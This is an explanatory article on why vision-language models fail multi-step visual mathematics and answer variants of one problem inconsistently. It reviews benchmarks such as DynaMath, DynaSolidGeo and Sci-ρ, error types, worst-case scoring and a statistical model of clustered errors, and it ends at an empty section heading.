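# Why vision-language models fail at multi-step visual mathematics and answer variants of one problem inconsistently

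## How vision-language models answer mathematics problems and how they are tested

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as well as models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A common test for these models is visual mathematics, where a figure contains part of the information, such as the angles marked in a triangle, the graph of a function or the bars of a chart. The model has to read that information from the figure and then reason through several steps to an answer.

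A model that solves one such problem may fail when its details change. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMATH*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, graphs of f(x) = |x − a|, a V-shaped curve with its corner at x = a, and asked whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. It is, unless a = 0. GPT-4o answered correctly for some values of a but consistently gave the wrong answer for many others, although moving the corner makes the question no harder for a person. The original problem in such a test is called the seed problem, and a variant is a version that needs the same method but differs in its numbers, figure, labels or wording. Several different faults could make a model solve one variant and fail another, and they are easier to tell apart once we know how a model gets from a figure to an answer.

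### From figure to answer

Most current systems combine a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) both describe this layout. In Qwen3-VL, the encoder divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what is there. The connecting network then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 28 × 28 = 784 visual tokens, a count that *VTCBench* (2025) also gives. Some systems limit the number of tokens per image. *GroundAnything* (2026), which reuses the encoder of Kimi K3, allows at most 1,024, so a large scan loses resolution.

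The visual tokens then join the question in the language model's input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the older Qwen2.5-VL adds image vectors to the context like the vector of any other token. The language model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token can draw on the image, the question and everything written so far. The model usually writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This reasoning greatly affects the score. In the Qwen team's tests, GPT-5 scored 84.1% on MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, at its high reasoning setting and 43.0% at its minimal one.

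The system has no written list of the figure's facts before the chain of thought begins. A fact such as "angle B is 45 degrees" is only implicit in a few vectors until the language model puts it into words. The encoder, which has to preserve such details, is also small compared with the rest of the model. Kimi K3's encoder has 401 million parameters (adjustable numbers) out of 2.8 trillion, or about one in 7,000, according to Kimi's model card. A small encoder isn't necessarily a poor one, but developers do worry about lost detail. Qwen3-VL takes features from three different levels of its encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model, to preserve low-level visual information alongside the more abstract kind.

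Models gain much of their skill at long problems from two later kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and receives a reward, which in mathematics is usually for a correct final answer. Neither guarantees that the model uses the picture. The Kimi team found that Kimi K2.5 sometimes ignored its visual input after fine-tuning on text alone, and followed up with reinforcement learning on tasks that a model cannot solve without using the image.

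### One problem and several ways to get it wrong

In an invented example, a figure shows a triangle ABC with a point D on side BC and a line from A to D. The angle at B is labelled 45°, and the angle between AB and AD is labelled 35°. Matching tick marks on AD and DC indicate that they are equal in length. The task is to find the angle at C.

The model first has to read the two labels and the tick marks. Then it has to choose which theorems to use. An exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so angle ADC is angle B plus angle BAD. Since AD and DC are equal, triangle ADC has equal angles at A and C. Finally, the model has to calculate 45 + 35 = 80 and (180 − 80) / 2 = 50, which gives the answer, 50°.

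A perception error is a wrong reading of what the figure shows. If the model places the tick marks on AD and AC, it has a wrong relation between the sides, and correct reasoning from that relation gives 80°. If it instead reads the 45° as 35°, all the relations are correct but one value is wrong, and the answer is 55°.

A reasoning error is a wrong inference or calculation from facts that the model read correctly. In a symbolic slip, the model uses a wrong relation but does the arithmetic correctly. For example, it might subtract 45 and 35 from 180, get 100, and take this for angle ADC when it is the adjacent angle, ADB. The model then answers 40°. In a numerical slip, the model uses the right relations but miscalculates a value, such as when it adds 45 and 35, gets 70, and answers 55°.

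So 55° can come from a misread label or from bad addition, and a reader who sees only the final answer can't tell which. The chain of thought often helps, because a line such as "angle B = 35°" shows the misreading, but only as far as the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, which is not certain.

A model can also pass separate tests of reading and reasoning but fail on the full problem, which is an integration error. For example, the model correctly reads the label at B as 45° and identifies AD and DC as the equal segments. Given all the facts in words and no figure, it correctly finds 50°. But when it gets the figure and the question together, it answers 40°. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) count integration errors as a separate category and object to the usual practice of reporting a single accuracy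 score, which combines all kinds of error.

### The standard benchmarks and their scores

That practice goes back to static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. MathVista, from 2023, mixes many kinds of tasks, including some on function plots and statistical charts. MathVerse, from 2024, has 2,612 problems in plane geometry, solid geometry and functions. *MIRL* (2026) reports that annotators rewrote each problem in six versions, with different amounts of information in the text and the picture. MATH-Vision, also from 2024, takes its problems from real mathematics competitions. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reports that it covers 16 disciplines, including topology and graph theory.

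These tests were hard for the models of their day. *Insight-V++* (2026) lists baseline scores for GPT-4o of 40.6% on MathVerse and 31.1% on MATH-Vision. In July 2026, *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reported MATH-Vision scores between 94% and 96% for Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 98% for all three when they could run Python code. In August, Qwen reported 90.0% without code for Qwen3.8-27B, a model about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Neither laboratory still includes MathVista or MathVerse in its results table.

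| Model | Reported in | Date | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) | MATH-Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Insight-V++* | March 2026 (model of 2024) | – | 40.6 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | November 2025 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking mode | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | November 2025 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Kimi K2.5* | February 2026 | 89.8 | – | 86.1 |
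| Kimi K2.5 | *Kimi K2.5* | February 2026 | 90.1 | – | 84.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi | July 2026 | – | – | 94.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kimi | July 2026 | – | – | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi | July 2026 | – | – | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen | August 2026 | – | – | 90.0 |

*Scores without code or other tools. The MathVista and MathVerse figures are for the smaller "mini" test sets.*

The trend is clear, but small differences between rows mean little because laboratories run their competitors' models under their own settings. *Kimi K2.5* reports a MATH-Vision score of 77.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the Qwen team reports only 65.5% for the model's successor, Opus 4.6. The Qwen team also corrected some wrong answers in the MATH-Vision answer key. Near the top of the scale, a few such errors can affect scores as much as a real difference between two models.

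### What a single score leaves open

Even a perfectly measured score on fixed problems can have more than one cause. Zou and colleagues point out that the text and picture of each problem stay the same in all three benchmarks, so a model can score well by memorising patterns from its training data. The problems have been public for years, and it is hard for outsiders to rule out contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. More than half of the questions are multiple choice, and a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. The wording of some questions also gives away so much that a model hardly needs the figure. When the Qwen team prepared worked examples for Qwen3-VL, it removed every picture-based mathematics problem that one of its models could solve without the picture. Evaluators can run the same check on a benchmark by withholding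 the images, which is called a question-only control.

A model with an average score of 90% could always solve nine problems in ten and never solve the tenth, or it could have a 90% chance of solving each problem. A single pass through a fixed test cannot distinguish these two models, although they would behave very differently on variants of the problems.

Recall does not explain all of the rise in scores. The leading models of late 2026 solve open research problems in mathematics, whose answers no training set could have contained. *VP ≠ VNP* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes Anthropic's November proof, verified with the proof checker Lean, that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the matrix's size. OpenAI proved the same separation, and that month it also proved exactly how fast the number of multiplications in matrix multiplication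 must grow. Fortnow's blog also records a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A lack of mathematical ability therefore cannot by itself explain why a model of this generation would fail to add two angles in a triangle. It may still explain such failures in GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and many of the best-known failures come from models of that age.

Research problems of this sort reach a model as text and symbols, though, so they don't test whether it can read a figure. The Kimi table that shows about 95% on MATH-Vision also includes PerceptionBench, an in-house test of elementary visual perception, on which Kimi K3 scored 58.5%, Claude Fable 5 57.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.7%. Moonshot wrote that test and chose its difficulty, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure a perception gap. Perception is also improving quickly. On BabyVision, another perception benchmark, Qwen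 reports a rise from 28.9% to 65.7% without code between two successive 27-billion-parameter models. Still, the low scores make it plausible that a model that is very good at mathematics can misread a figure before it starts on the mathematics.

### Candidate explanations and what they predict

Five explanations compete for any given failure on a variant. They can combine, but each predicts a different pattern when someone changes the problem.

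The simplest explanation for inconsistent answers is random error. Models usually choose each token partly by chance, so two runs on the same problem can produce different answers. If chance is the only cause, failures should show no pattern across the variants, and a second run on a failed variant should often succeed. Chance alone can make a model look unreliable, since a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of ten variants solves all ten only about 35% of the time.

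Misreading should be more common when details are hard to see. In the triangle problem, a smaller label or a tick mark close to a crossing line would raise the error rate, while a clean redrawing of the same facts would lower it. The wrong answers should also fit a slightly different figure, as 55° fits a triangle whose label at B is 35°. Stating the facts in words should eliminate these errors.

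If a model's error comes from its reasoning, describing the figure in words will not fix it. A model that confuses angle ADC with a neighbouring angle should do so whether the facts come from a drawing or a sentence, and it should repeat the error on most variants, whatever their numbers. Arithmetic errors would depend on the numbers, because 45 + 35 is easier than 47.8 + 36.5.

If a model has failed integration, it should be able to name the labels in any variant and solve any variant stated in words, and fail only when it must do both at once. This would probably get worse as the model has to carry over more facts from the figure, though the definition does not require it.

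A memorised answer is an answer or solution pattern that the model reproduces from training even though the current problem calls for a different one. A model that relies on memorised answers should do well on the published seed problem and worse on its variants. For example, it still answers 50° after the 45° is changed to 65°, when the answer should be 40°. Sometimes it would answer 50° even without the figure. The Qwen team addressed a milder form of this problem in Qwen3-VL, using a stage of reinforcement learning to make the model unlearn "strong but flawed knowledge priors" from fine-tuning. The exercises included counting objects in pictures that defy expectation.

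Real cases often fit more than one of these. With the shifted V-shaped graphs, GPT-4o repeatedly placed the sharp corner at x = 0. The textbook function |x| has its corner there, so memory is a likely cause, but a model that cannot locate a point on an axis might give the same answer. One way to find out is to ask only where the corner is. If a model answers "at x = 2" but then, on the full question, calls the function non-differentiable at 0, it can evidently read the graph. The remaining explanations are memory, faulty reasoning or a failure of integration.

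## Generating many variants of one problem

The question about the V-shaped graph is one of 501 seed problems in DynaMath, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Each seed is a small program that generates new versions of the problem, each with a figure and the correct answer. Evaluators can therefore count how many versions of one problem a model solves.

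### How DynaMath generates and scores its variants

About 45% of the seeds come from existing collections, including 107 from MathVista and 27 from MATH-Vision. The team found most of the others online and wrote 38 from scratch. They kept the problems fairly easy, at about the level of MathVista and MathVerse, to test reliability rather than the limits of a model's ability. A quarter of the seeds cover statistics and charts, another fifth cover function graphs and coordinate geometry, and only 15 seeds cover solid geometry.

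When a program runs, it picks random values within set limits, calculates the answer from them and draws the matching figure. In 31 of the programs the picture stays fixed and only the text changes. The programs use seven kinds of variation, usually one per seed:

- numerical values, such as the entries of a matrix
- geometric transformations, which change a shape's angles, size or position
- function types, for example a parabola in place of a straight line
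- colours of objects or curves
- symbolic substitutions, such as a different arithmetic operation
- the structure of a graph in the sense of a network, with different nodes and links
- real-life contexts, such as the dates on a calendar

About 17% of the programs can produce over a million variants, while about 7% can produce ten at most.

For the main test, Zou and colleagues generated ten variants of every seed, or 5,010 questions. They scored the answers in two ways. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model answers variant j of seed i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With N seeds and M variants of each, the two scores are

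average-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ c(i, j)

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j)

Average-case accuracy is the share of all 5,010 questions that the model answers correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of seeds for which the model gets every variant right, so a seed with nine correct answers out of ten counts the same as a seed with none. Adding variants can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, so a worst-case score over ten variants isn't comparable with one over three. The paper also reports the ratio of worst-case to average-case accuracy, which it calls reasoning robustness.

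A third measure, repetition consistency, is about identical questions. The evaluators ask the same variant K more times and count how often the model repeats its original answer:

repetition consistency = (1/K) × (number of repetitions that match the original answer)

This measures agreement and not correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a repetition consistency of 100%.

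### The V-shaped graph, worked through

A function is differentiable at a point if its graph has a well-defined slope there. The V-shaped graph has slope −1 to the left of its corner and +1 to the right, so the function is differentiable everywhere except at the corner. A model therefore only needs to determine from the figure whether the corner is at 0.

GPT-4o answered correctly when the corner was at the origin. When Zou and colleagues ran the ten variants, it answered one correctly in every repetition and another wrongly with a repetition consistency of 90%. The other eight had their corner away from x = 0, and GPT-4o got seven of them wrong because it placed the corner at x = 0. With two correct answers out of ten, the seed adds 0.2 to the sum behind the average-case score and nothing to the sum behind the worst-case score.

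### What the models of 2024 scored

The gap between the two scores was large for every model. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of all questions correctly but solved all ten variants of only 34.7% of the seeds. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very slightly better on both.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Average case (%) | Worst case (%) | Repetition consistency (%) | Seeds with consistent failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
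| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 35.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 34.7 | 94.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 26.9 | 92.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1 | 28.3 | 98.9 | 29.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.1 | 13.8 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.6 | 1.8 | – | – |

*Scores on DynaMath from Zou and colleagues, without worked examples in the prompt.*

The gap varied by topic. GPT-4o fell from 76.9% to 54.9% in algebra and from 58.1% to 18.8% in graph theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.3% to 18.6% in analytic geometry, the topic that includes most of the function graphs. GPT-4o was most sensitive to changes in network structure, geometric shape and function type, all of which alter the drawing. Worked examples in the prompt didn't make the models more reliable. With three examples, GPT-4o's average rose to 64.9%, but its worst-case score fell to 32.3%.

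Zou and colleagues asked four of the models each of 501 questions five times to separate random slips from trouble with particular variants. The models repeated their first answer 92% to 99% of the time. But the researchers ran all these tests at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 a model nearly always picks the most probable one. High agreement is therefore expected at this setting, and it may be lower at the settings people normally use.

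The last column of the table is more direct evidence. It gives the share of seeds for which a model solved some variants but failed at least one other with the same wrong answer in all five or ten repetitions. GPT-4o did this on 21.8% of the seeds (about 109), a third of the roughly 327 seeds on which it missed at least one variant. On the rest it either failed all ten variants or gave wrong answers that varied between repetitions. The two open models failed consistently on more seeds, but their answers also vary less between repetitions, which makes it easier for them to meet the condition of giving the same wrong answer every time.

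### What kinds of mistakes they made

Zou and colleagues also read through the reasoning behind 169 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and sorted them by cause:

| Type of error | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Figure reading | 33.1 |
| Reasoning | 26.6 |
| Calculation | 18.9 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 17.8 |
| Knowledge | 3.6 |

Some errors could fit more than one of these types. In one example, the model took a quarter circle for a 45-degree sector. In another, it stated that the outer nodes of a network had no links between them, although the network contained a cycle. The paper counts both as hallucinations, but they could just as well be perception errors. If all hallucinations were perception errors, misread figures would account for half of the total errors. In a third example, Claude took the 8-foot slanted side of a parallelogram for its height. The paper counts this as a reasoning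 error because the model should have calculated the height from the numbers given, but it could also have misread what the 8 referred to.

The method may cause some of the calculation errors. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the variants use random numbers, whereas textbook authors choose numbers that work out neatly. A variant can therefore be harder than its seed even though the steps are the same.

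This analysis also doesn't directly address consistency. Claude gave about 1,760 wrong answers over the ten variants, and the sample of 169 is close to the number that a single variant of each seed would produce. The sample shows why Claude failed problems in general, and it includes problems that Claude would have failed in any version. Finding out why a model solves one variant and fails the next would require comparing its reasoning on the two. The comparison would also need to check the reasoning behind correct answers, since Qwen2-VL-72B reached the right answer to one variant after misreading its figure.

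### The "memorisation phenomenon"

One seed question shows a sine-like wave and asks for its period, the distance after which it repeats. The textbook sine function has a period of 2π, and Claude usually answered 2π even when the figure showed a period of π or 4π. Zou and colleagues call this memorisation and report that it accounted for seven (4.1%) of 171 wrongly answered questions, though the paper's breakdown of errors gives the total as 169.

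Seven cases are too few to show that models generally recite answers. As with the V-shaped graph, a model that can't read the axis might also give the textbook answer. Tests designed to detect recall are better evidence than a count of repeated answers.

A new prompt told the models to examine the image carefully, justify each step and avoid memorised answers. GPT-4o's average rose from 63.7% to 65.6% and its worst case from 34.7% to 36.1%, so the ratio between them barely changed. GPT-4o still put the corner of the shifted V at 0, and Claude still answered 2π.

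In another experiment, the prompt contained three variants of a seed as worked examples, and the model then had to solve a fourth. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 64.5% to 65.3%, and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 53.7% to 57.4%. Even when the worked example was the test question itself, the two models scored just 73.1% and 77.0%. So seeing a few variants did little to help these models solve another. But examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training on thousands of variants, and the paper leaves open what such training would do.

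### Two problems with the comparisons

Zou and colleagues tested twenty students and graduates in science and engineering on the variants. Each answered about 50 questions, drawn from two new variants of every seed. They scored 77.3% on average, well above the models of 2024. They still missed more than one question in five, although Zou and colleagues describe the variants as posing no challenge to humans.

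More importantly, the human score of 77.3% is an average-case score. The human test used only two variants per seed, so it cannot produce a worst-case score over ten. People misread graphs and make arithmetic mistakes, so they too would get at least one variant wrong for some seeds. DynaMath shows that the 2024 models were inconsistent, but it does not show how much more inconsistent they were than people.

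The scores by difficulty also contain an error. On undergraduate problems, the paper lists an average of 33.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a worst case of 33.5%. The worst-case score cannot be higher than the average, because a seed counts towards it only if the model gets all ten variants right, and that seed then counts in full towards the average too.

The worst-case scores seem correct. When weighted by the number of seeds at each level (63 elementary, 277 high school and 161 undergraduate), they match the overall figures for both GPT-4o and Claude. The models' average scores do not match when weighted the same way. GPT-4o's, for example, come to 54.6% instead of the reported 63.7%. If its elementary and high school averages are correct, GPT-4o must have averaged about 65% on undergraduate problems, not the 36.8% in the table. The human scores do match, so the error seems to be in the models'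 undergraduate averages.

This undermines the paper's conclusion that the models' average accuracy falls as problems get harder while people's stays about the same. If GPT-4o scored 65% on undergraduate problems, it did slightly better on them than on high-school problems, where it scored 61.8%. The overall scores don't depend on this column, and the scores by topic agree with them to within half a point.

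### Solid geometry from random viewpoints

DynaMath has only 15 seeds for solid geometry, too few to test models well on flat drawings of three-dimensional objects. *DynaSolidGeo* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 503 such problems, none of them multiple choice, from Chinese university entrance exams, American competitions and training books. Its programs change the labels, the measurements and the camera angle from which the figure is drawn.

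The team generated three variants of each seed problem, 1,509 questions in total, and tested models from 2025 at temperature 0. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at 70.8%, followed by the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking at 65.6%. Counting problems were the hardest. GPT-5 solved 20.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 30.5%, although these problems came from only 35 seeds.

Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind correct answers. A second language model compared each solution with one written by an expert and gave it a score between 0 and 1. A correct answer with a reasoning score of at least 0.75 counted towards "process-qualified accuracy". By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 52.6%, while Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking's hardly changed. GPT-5 has no such score because its full reasoning isn't available. Roughly one in seven of Gemini's correct answers fell short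 of the reasoning threshold, which suggests that the reasoning didn't support those answers, though the judging model may have scored some of them wrongly.

All models did worse on the variants than on the original problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the most, 20.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues take the drop as a sign of contamination and memorisation, which it may be, but the variants differ from the originals in other ways too. People who draw exam figures usually choose a view that keeps the important edges apart, while a random camera angle may hide them. Random measurements also make the arithmetic messier. The drop was smaller for models that write long chains of thought, which Wu and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation is that these models have more room to work through an awkward calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 1,000 tokens per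 answer in this test, against 8,500 for GPT-5. Its short answers probably also explain part of its low overall score of 32.7%.

DynaSolidGeo reports less about consistency than its design allows, because its three measures are all averages over the three sets of variants. These averages can hide inconsistency, since a model could score 70% on each set while failing different problems each time. The appendix nevertheless describes the closed models as strongly robust because their accuracy varied by less than four points between sets. Accuracy varied more for some other models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 49.7% on one set and 59.6% on another, although both contained the same 503 problems with different details.

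The paper also sorts the errors of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, by type. Perception errors were the most common for both, followed by logic errors.

### More subjects, more languages and newer models

*Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, June 2026) is the most useful update to DynaMath. It uses the same two accuracy scores, again over ten variants, and the models it tests include one from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The benchmark has 606 seeds in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, each in seven languages. Science graduates, advanced students and olympiad medallists wrote the programs that generate the variants, using only problems that a model can't solve without the image. A script checked that every program could produce at least ten different variants.

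| Model | Maths, average (%) | Maths, worst case (%) | Chemistry, average (%) | Chemistry, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3 | 72.4 | 94.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 66.3 | 91.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 60.3 | 90.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 82.1 | 49.2 | 88.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.5 | 25.6 | 83.6 | 47.4 |

*English-language scores on Sci-ρ from Azmi and colleagues.*

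In mathematics, GPT-5.4's worst-case score is 18 points below its average, compared with 29 points for GPT-4o on DynaMath. The tests differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-5.4's worst-case score of 72% is much higher than GPT-4o's 35%. Both scores are worth reporting because average accuracy alone can hide most of the difference in reliability between two models. In chemistry, the two Qwen3.5 models' averages are three points apart, but their worst-case scores are almost 23 points apart.

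GPT-5.4's mistakes are concentrated on a minority of problems. It answered 463 of the 6,060 English questions incorrectly, and its worst-case scores imply that these errors came from about 134 of the 606 seeds, or three to four per affected seed on average. Azmi and colleagues did not measure repetition consistency, so they can't tell whether the model would fail the same variants on a second attempt.

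GPT-5.4's error rate also depended on what was changed in the problem. It was 37% when the colours changed, though only 100 questions were of this kind. It was below 10% for every other kind of change, and lowest, at 5.5%, for changed numbers. More than half of the wrong answers came from variants with different shapes or a different arrangement of objects. A model that mostly recited stored answers should have had more trouble with new numbers.

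A manual check of 52 seeds with wrong answers supports the same conclusion. Azmi and colleagues attribute 63.5% of these failures to misread figures, 28.8% to faulty logic, missing knowledge or invented facts, and 7.7% to calculation. The share of misread figures is almost twice that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DynaMath, though the exact shares aren't comparable because the two studies define their categories differently and cover different subjects. As models get better at mathematics, misreadings would plausibly make up more of the remaining errors.

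One of GPT-5.4's failures shows how hard such cases can be to classify. In the figure, a line crosses a parabola at A and B, and the task is to find the point T where the tangent to the parabola is parallel to that line. On any parabola of this kind, the x-coordinate of T is exactly halfway between those of A and B. In one variant, A is at x = −2.48 and B is at x = 1.68, so T is at x = (−2.48 + 1.68) / 2 = −0.40, and GPT-5.4 answered correctly. In another, the correct answer was 0.01. GPT-5.4 started on the right calculation, but then described the points as roughly symmetric and gave a wrong answer.

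Azmi and colleagues conclude that the picture, in which T appears to be close to 0, overrode the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but the scoring rule also plays a part. It accepts answers within 1% of the correct value, here 0.0001. An answer of 0 would count as wrong, although an error that small would be hard to see on the graph. In the first variant, the rule allowed an error forty times as large. Some of the inconsistency that these benchmarks measure may therefore come from scoring some variants more strictly than others.

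The language of the question hardly affected GPT-5.4 or the Gemini models. Smaller models lost accuracy outside English, most of all in Swahili.

### DynaMath scores in 2026

Developers still use DynaMath, and their models now score far higher than those of 2024. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.5 announcement lists 86.8% for GPT-5.2, 86.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 model, 85.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached 87.7%, according to Qwen. Its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 85.6% in Qwen's tests, so differences of one or two points probably mean little.

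These tables give one DynaMath score per model without labeling it as average-case or worst-case. It is almost certainly the average, because the 87.7% that Qwen reports for DynaMath is much closer to Qwen3.5-27B's average on the mathematics problems in Sci-ρ (85.1%) than to its worst case on them (60.3%). If so, the best models have passed the human average of 77.3%.

Recent worst-case scores for DynaMath are harder to find and mostly cover small models. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a study of a new training method, uses worst-case accuracy over all ten variants as the benchmark's main score and reports it for versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Uni-OPD* (2026), another training study from the same month, reports average accuracy instead. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, separately lists "DynaMath-W" with a top score of 60.5%. The W may stand for "worst",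 but the entry doesn't define it. For the leading laboratories' models, the closest substitute is Sci-ρ, on which GPT-5.4 failed at least one variant of more than a quarter of the mathematics problems.

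## Telling random error from failure on particular variants

Random errors alone would create a gap between a model's average and worst-case scores, like the gaps for GPT-4o on DynaMath and GPT-5.4 on Sci-ρ. To distinguish random errors from failure on particular variants, we need to know how large a gap chance would produce and whether the model repeats its errors when asked the same question again.

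### What the gap between the two scores means

If GPT-4o had a 63.7% chance of answering any DynaMath question correctly, whatever the seed, and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten variants of about 1% of the seeds (0.637¹⁰ ≈ 0.011). If it instead solved every variant of some seeds and none of the others, its worst-case score would equal its average, 63.7%. Its observed worst-case score is 34.7%, about halfway between these extremes, so its errors cluster by seed.

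A beta-binomial model can measure this clustering. It gives each seed its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and treats the variants of a seed as independent attempts with that probability. Three formulas follow:

average-case accuracy = α / (α + β)

chance that all M variants are right = Πᵢ (α + i) / (α + β + i), for i = 0 to M − 1

correlation between two variants of a seed = 1 / (α + β + 1)

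With the average fixed at 0.637, setting α + β to about 0.78 (α ≈ 0.50, β ≈ 0.28) reproduces the worst-case score. GPT-4o then has a 63.7% chance of getting the first variant right. If it does, its chance on the second rises to 84%. If it keeps answering correctly, its chance reaches 90% on the third and 97% on the tenth. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives a 34.6% chance of getting every variant right. If it gets the first variant wrong, its chance on the second is only 28%. The difference between 84% and 28%, about 0.56, is the correlation between variants of the same seed.

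The fitted model also implies that GPT-4o failed all ten variants of about 12% of the seeds and had mixed results on about 54%. These figures are rough because a model with two parameters will always fit two scores, and a distribution of another shape could give a different split.

The same calculation for GPT-5.4 on the mathematics questions of Sci-ρ gives a correlation of about 0.45. With an average of 90.3%, its worst-case score would have been 36% if its errors were independent, but the actual score was 72.4%. With GPT-4o's correlation and the same average, it would have been about 77%. As far as two different benchmarks can be compared, GPT-5.4 has a higher worst-case score than GPT-4o because it makes fewer errors, not because its errors cluster more.

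Clustering by seed mostly reflects that some problems are harder than others, which doesn't explain the mixed seeds. A model that solves five variants out of ten may have an even chance on each one, or it may always solve the same five. Only repeated trials can distinguish these cases, and the ones Zou and colleagues ran are enough for a rough estimate. If all the variation within a seed were due to chance on each run, two attempts at the identical question would agree in being right or wrong only 1 − 2 × 0.637 × 0.363 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 80% of the time. GPT-4o repeated its answer 94.1% of the time, so its attempts differed in correctness at most 6% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from chance alone. Chance therefore accounts for no more than about 30% of the variation within seeds, and the rest is due to particular variants.

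This estimate holds only for a temperature of 0, which suppresses chance. A test at ordinary settings needs many runs of every variant.

### Sixteen successes in a row

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google ran such a test on models from late 2026 in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 136 families of prompts, each with a seed and three variants that need the same skill. The tasks are meant to be easy for people. In one family, the model has to list the colours of certain letters in a multicoloured phrase, such as the second letter of every word or all the vowels. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times at their providers' default settings, without tools.

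The scores build on two measures from earlier work. If a model answers c out of n runs correctly, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs, drawn from the n without replacement, is correct. Pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. With k = 1, both are the ordinary accuracy c/n. A model that gets five of six runs right has a pass@1 of 83%, a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The family versions combine the four prompts, numbered j = 1 to 4:

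family pass@k = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pass@k of prompt j)

family pass^k = Πⱼ (pass^k of prompt j)

Family pass^4 therefore requires 16 correct runs, four for each prompt. Family pass@4 requires just one correct run among the 16.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) | Family pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
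| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

*Selected scores from Kelly and colleagues, at each model's highest tested reasoning effort.*

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single runs correctly, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Small differences in single-run accuracy become large differences in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs but more than 29 points behind on whole families. Part of that gap comes from the provider's safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs. Without these refusals, its family score would be 67.4%. The scores are also imprecise because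 there are only 136 families. The margin of error is about four points for GPT-6.2 Astra and five to eight points for most of the other models.

### Random slips and repeated failures in 2026

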